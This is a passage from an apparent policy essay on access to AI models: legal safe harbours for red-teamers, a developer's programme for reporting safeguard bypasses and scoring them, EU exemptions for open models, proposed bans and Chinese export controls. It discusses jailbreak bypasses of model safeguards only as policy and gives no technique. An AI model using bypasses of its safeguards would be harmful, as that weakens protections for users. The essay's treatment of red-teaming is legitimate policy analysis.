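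The decision disappointed researchers, but its reasoning explains why legal freedom is often not enough to study a closed model. A law can stop the state from prosecuting a tester while leaving the company free to close the tester's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, therefore proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and not to suspend those people's accounts. An independent body could decide in advance who qualifies, to keep criminals from posing as researchers.

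Companies invite some testing. In June Anthropic opened a programme through which security researchers can report ways around Fable 5's safeguards. But the company sets the conditions and can withdraw the invitation. The June order may also have made developers more wary of testing, because Amazon's report of a minor bypass ended with Anthropic taking its product off the market. A developer that expects this to happen again has a reason to keep testers out. Anthropic proposes to reduce the risk by scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A bypass like the one Amazon reported would score low on the first measure, so a government that used the scale would have had less reason to issue the order.

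People who test an open-weight model on their own machines need much less protection, because nobody can close their account. They may still need legal protection if the licence forbids certain tests or if their work reveals how to attack other people's systems.

### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. It excuses open-source models from most of the documentation. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a licence that excludes companies with more than a certain number of users does not count, so Meta's Llama 3.2 would not qualify.

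The act's partial exemption for open models does not cover those that pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Many of the largest models exceed that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

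It also leaves room for adaptation. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses at least roughly a third of the computing power used for the original training. A hospital that fine-tunes an assistant will use a tiny fraction of that, though it may still have to follow the rules for medical devices.

For models with published weights, the act's voluntary code of practice stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because developers cannot monitor a model after people have downloaded it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Özcan and colleagues doubt that voluntary commitments are enough, because one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases something comparable after very little testing. They cite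 Meta, which published its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

### Which of these are freedoms and which are entitlements

A proposal from the conservative Manhattan Institute comes closest to making developers publish weights. Leading US developers want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese rivals. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to developers that release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule that users can plan around, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers that declined the protection could keep all their weights private.

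| Measure | Freedom or entitlement | What it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's act | Freedom | Some protection from state and local limits on using models they already have |
| New Hampshire's amendment (rejected) | Freedom | The same kind of protection, in the constitution |
| Copyright exemption for AI research (refused) | Freedom | Protection from one law when they test a model |
| Promises to outside testers (proposed) | Freedom from lawsuits, and a limited entitlement to keep an account | Safer testing of closed models |
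| EU exemption for open models | Freedom | Fewer duties for developers who publish weights |
| EU summary of training data | Entitlement | A general account of what the model learned from |
| Manhattan Institute's bargain (proposed) | Conditional entitlement | Regular access to new weights |

Most measures that have become law protect freedoms rather than create entitlements, which are harder to pass because somebody has to pay for them or give something up. The EU's summary of training data is an exception, but it would not let a hospital search the data for bad dosing advice. The law therefore helps a programmer who has downloaded a model more than a hospital that subscribes to one.

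### Bans on models

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed warning signs, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In November, *Reason* magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

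Unlike a ban on open weights, this would prevent even the developers from keeping the model. It addresses Howard's fear that a few companies will become more powerful than everyone else, because nobody would have the most powerful systems. It would also be easier to enforce within the United States, since training a leading model takes many chips in a few large data centres. But without international agreements, it would not stop foreign developers from continuing.

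A ban on Chinese open models, which the Trump administration considered in the summer, would be hard to enforce because people all over the country already have them. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how such a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. To enforce the ban on derivatives, officials would have to prove which model each one came from, and researchers still have no reliable way to do this.

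A ban on AI models that are already public would mainly stop lawful users. The government could order Hugging Face to remove the files and cloud companies to stop hosting the models, and it could fine businesses that used them. Most hospitals and start-ups would obey, but a criminal with a copy on a private computer could keep using it and get new versions through file-sharing networks. The ban would also put off some casual offenders who don't know where else to find the models.

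A ban on future releases by American developers would be more effective, because there are few of them and they have a lot to lose, but developers elsewhere could go on publishing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Candidates include large supplies of chips and commercial hosting.

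China could stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, which an American ban could not do. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under these rules, foreigners could keep using a Chinese chatbot but lose the chance to get a copy of the model behind it.

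As drafted, though, the controls are fairly light on open models. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promise simplified licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives officials a list of what is leaving the country and a chance to object. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn in the summer that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards, so China had not acted on any such view by August.

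### What people say they want

Supporters of open models sometimes cite a survey that the start-up investor Y Combinator conducted among founders in its own network. Nearly half of those who answered said that open-weight models power their products. The figure appears in the July letter that Y Combinator signed against a ban on Chinese models. It shows that a ban would affect many start-ups, but founders are not typical citizens, and those who use open-weight models may not think that every model should be public.

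A survey of the public would have to ask about each level of access separately. Many people might want everyone to have a chatbot and independent experts to inspect it, yet object to strangers downloading a version that can break into a hospital's computers. If the survey asked only whether AI should be "open", their answers would depend on how they interpreted the word. The survey should also explain the drawbacks of each choice, because people who favour restriction in general may change their minds when they learn that it could leave their own hospital unable to fix its AI assistant.
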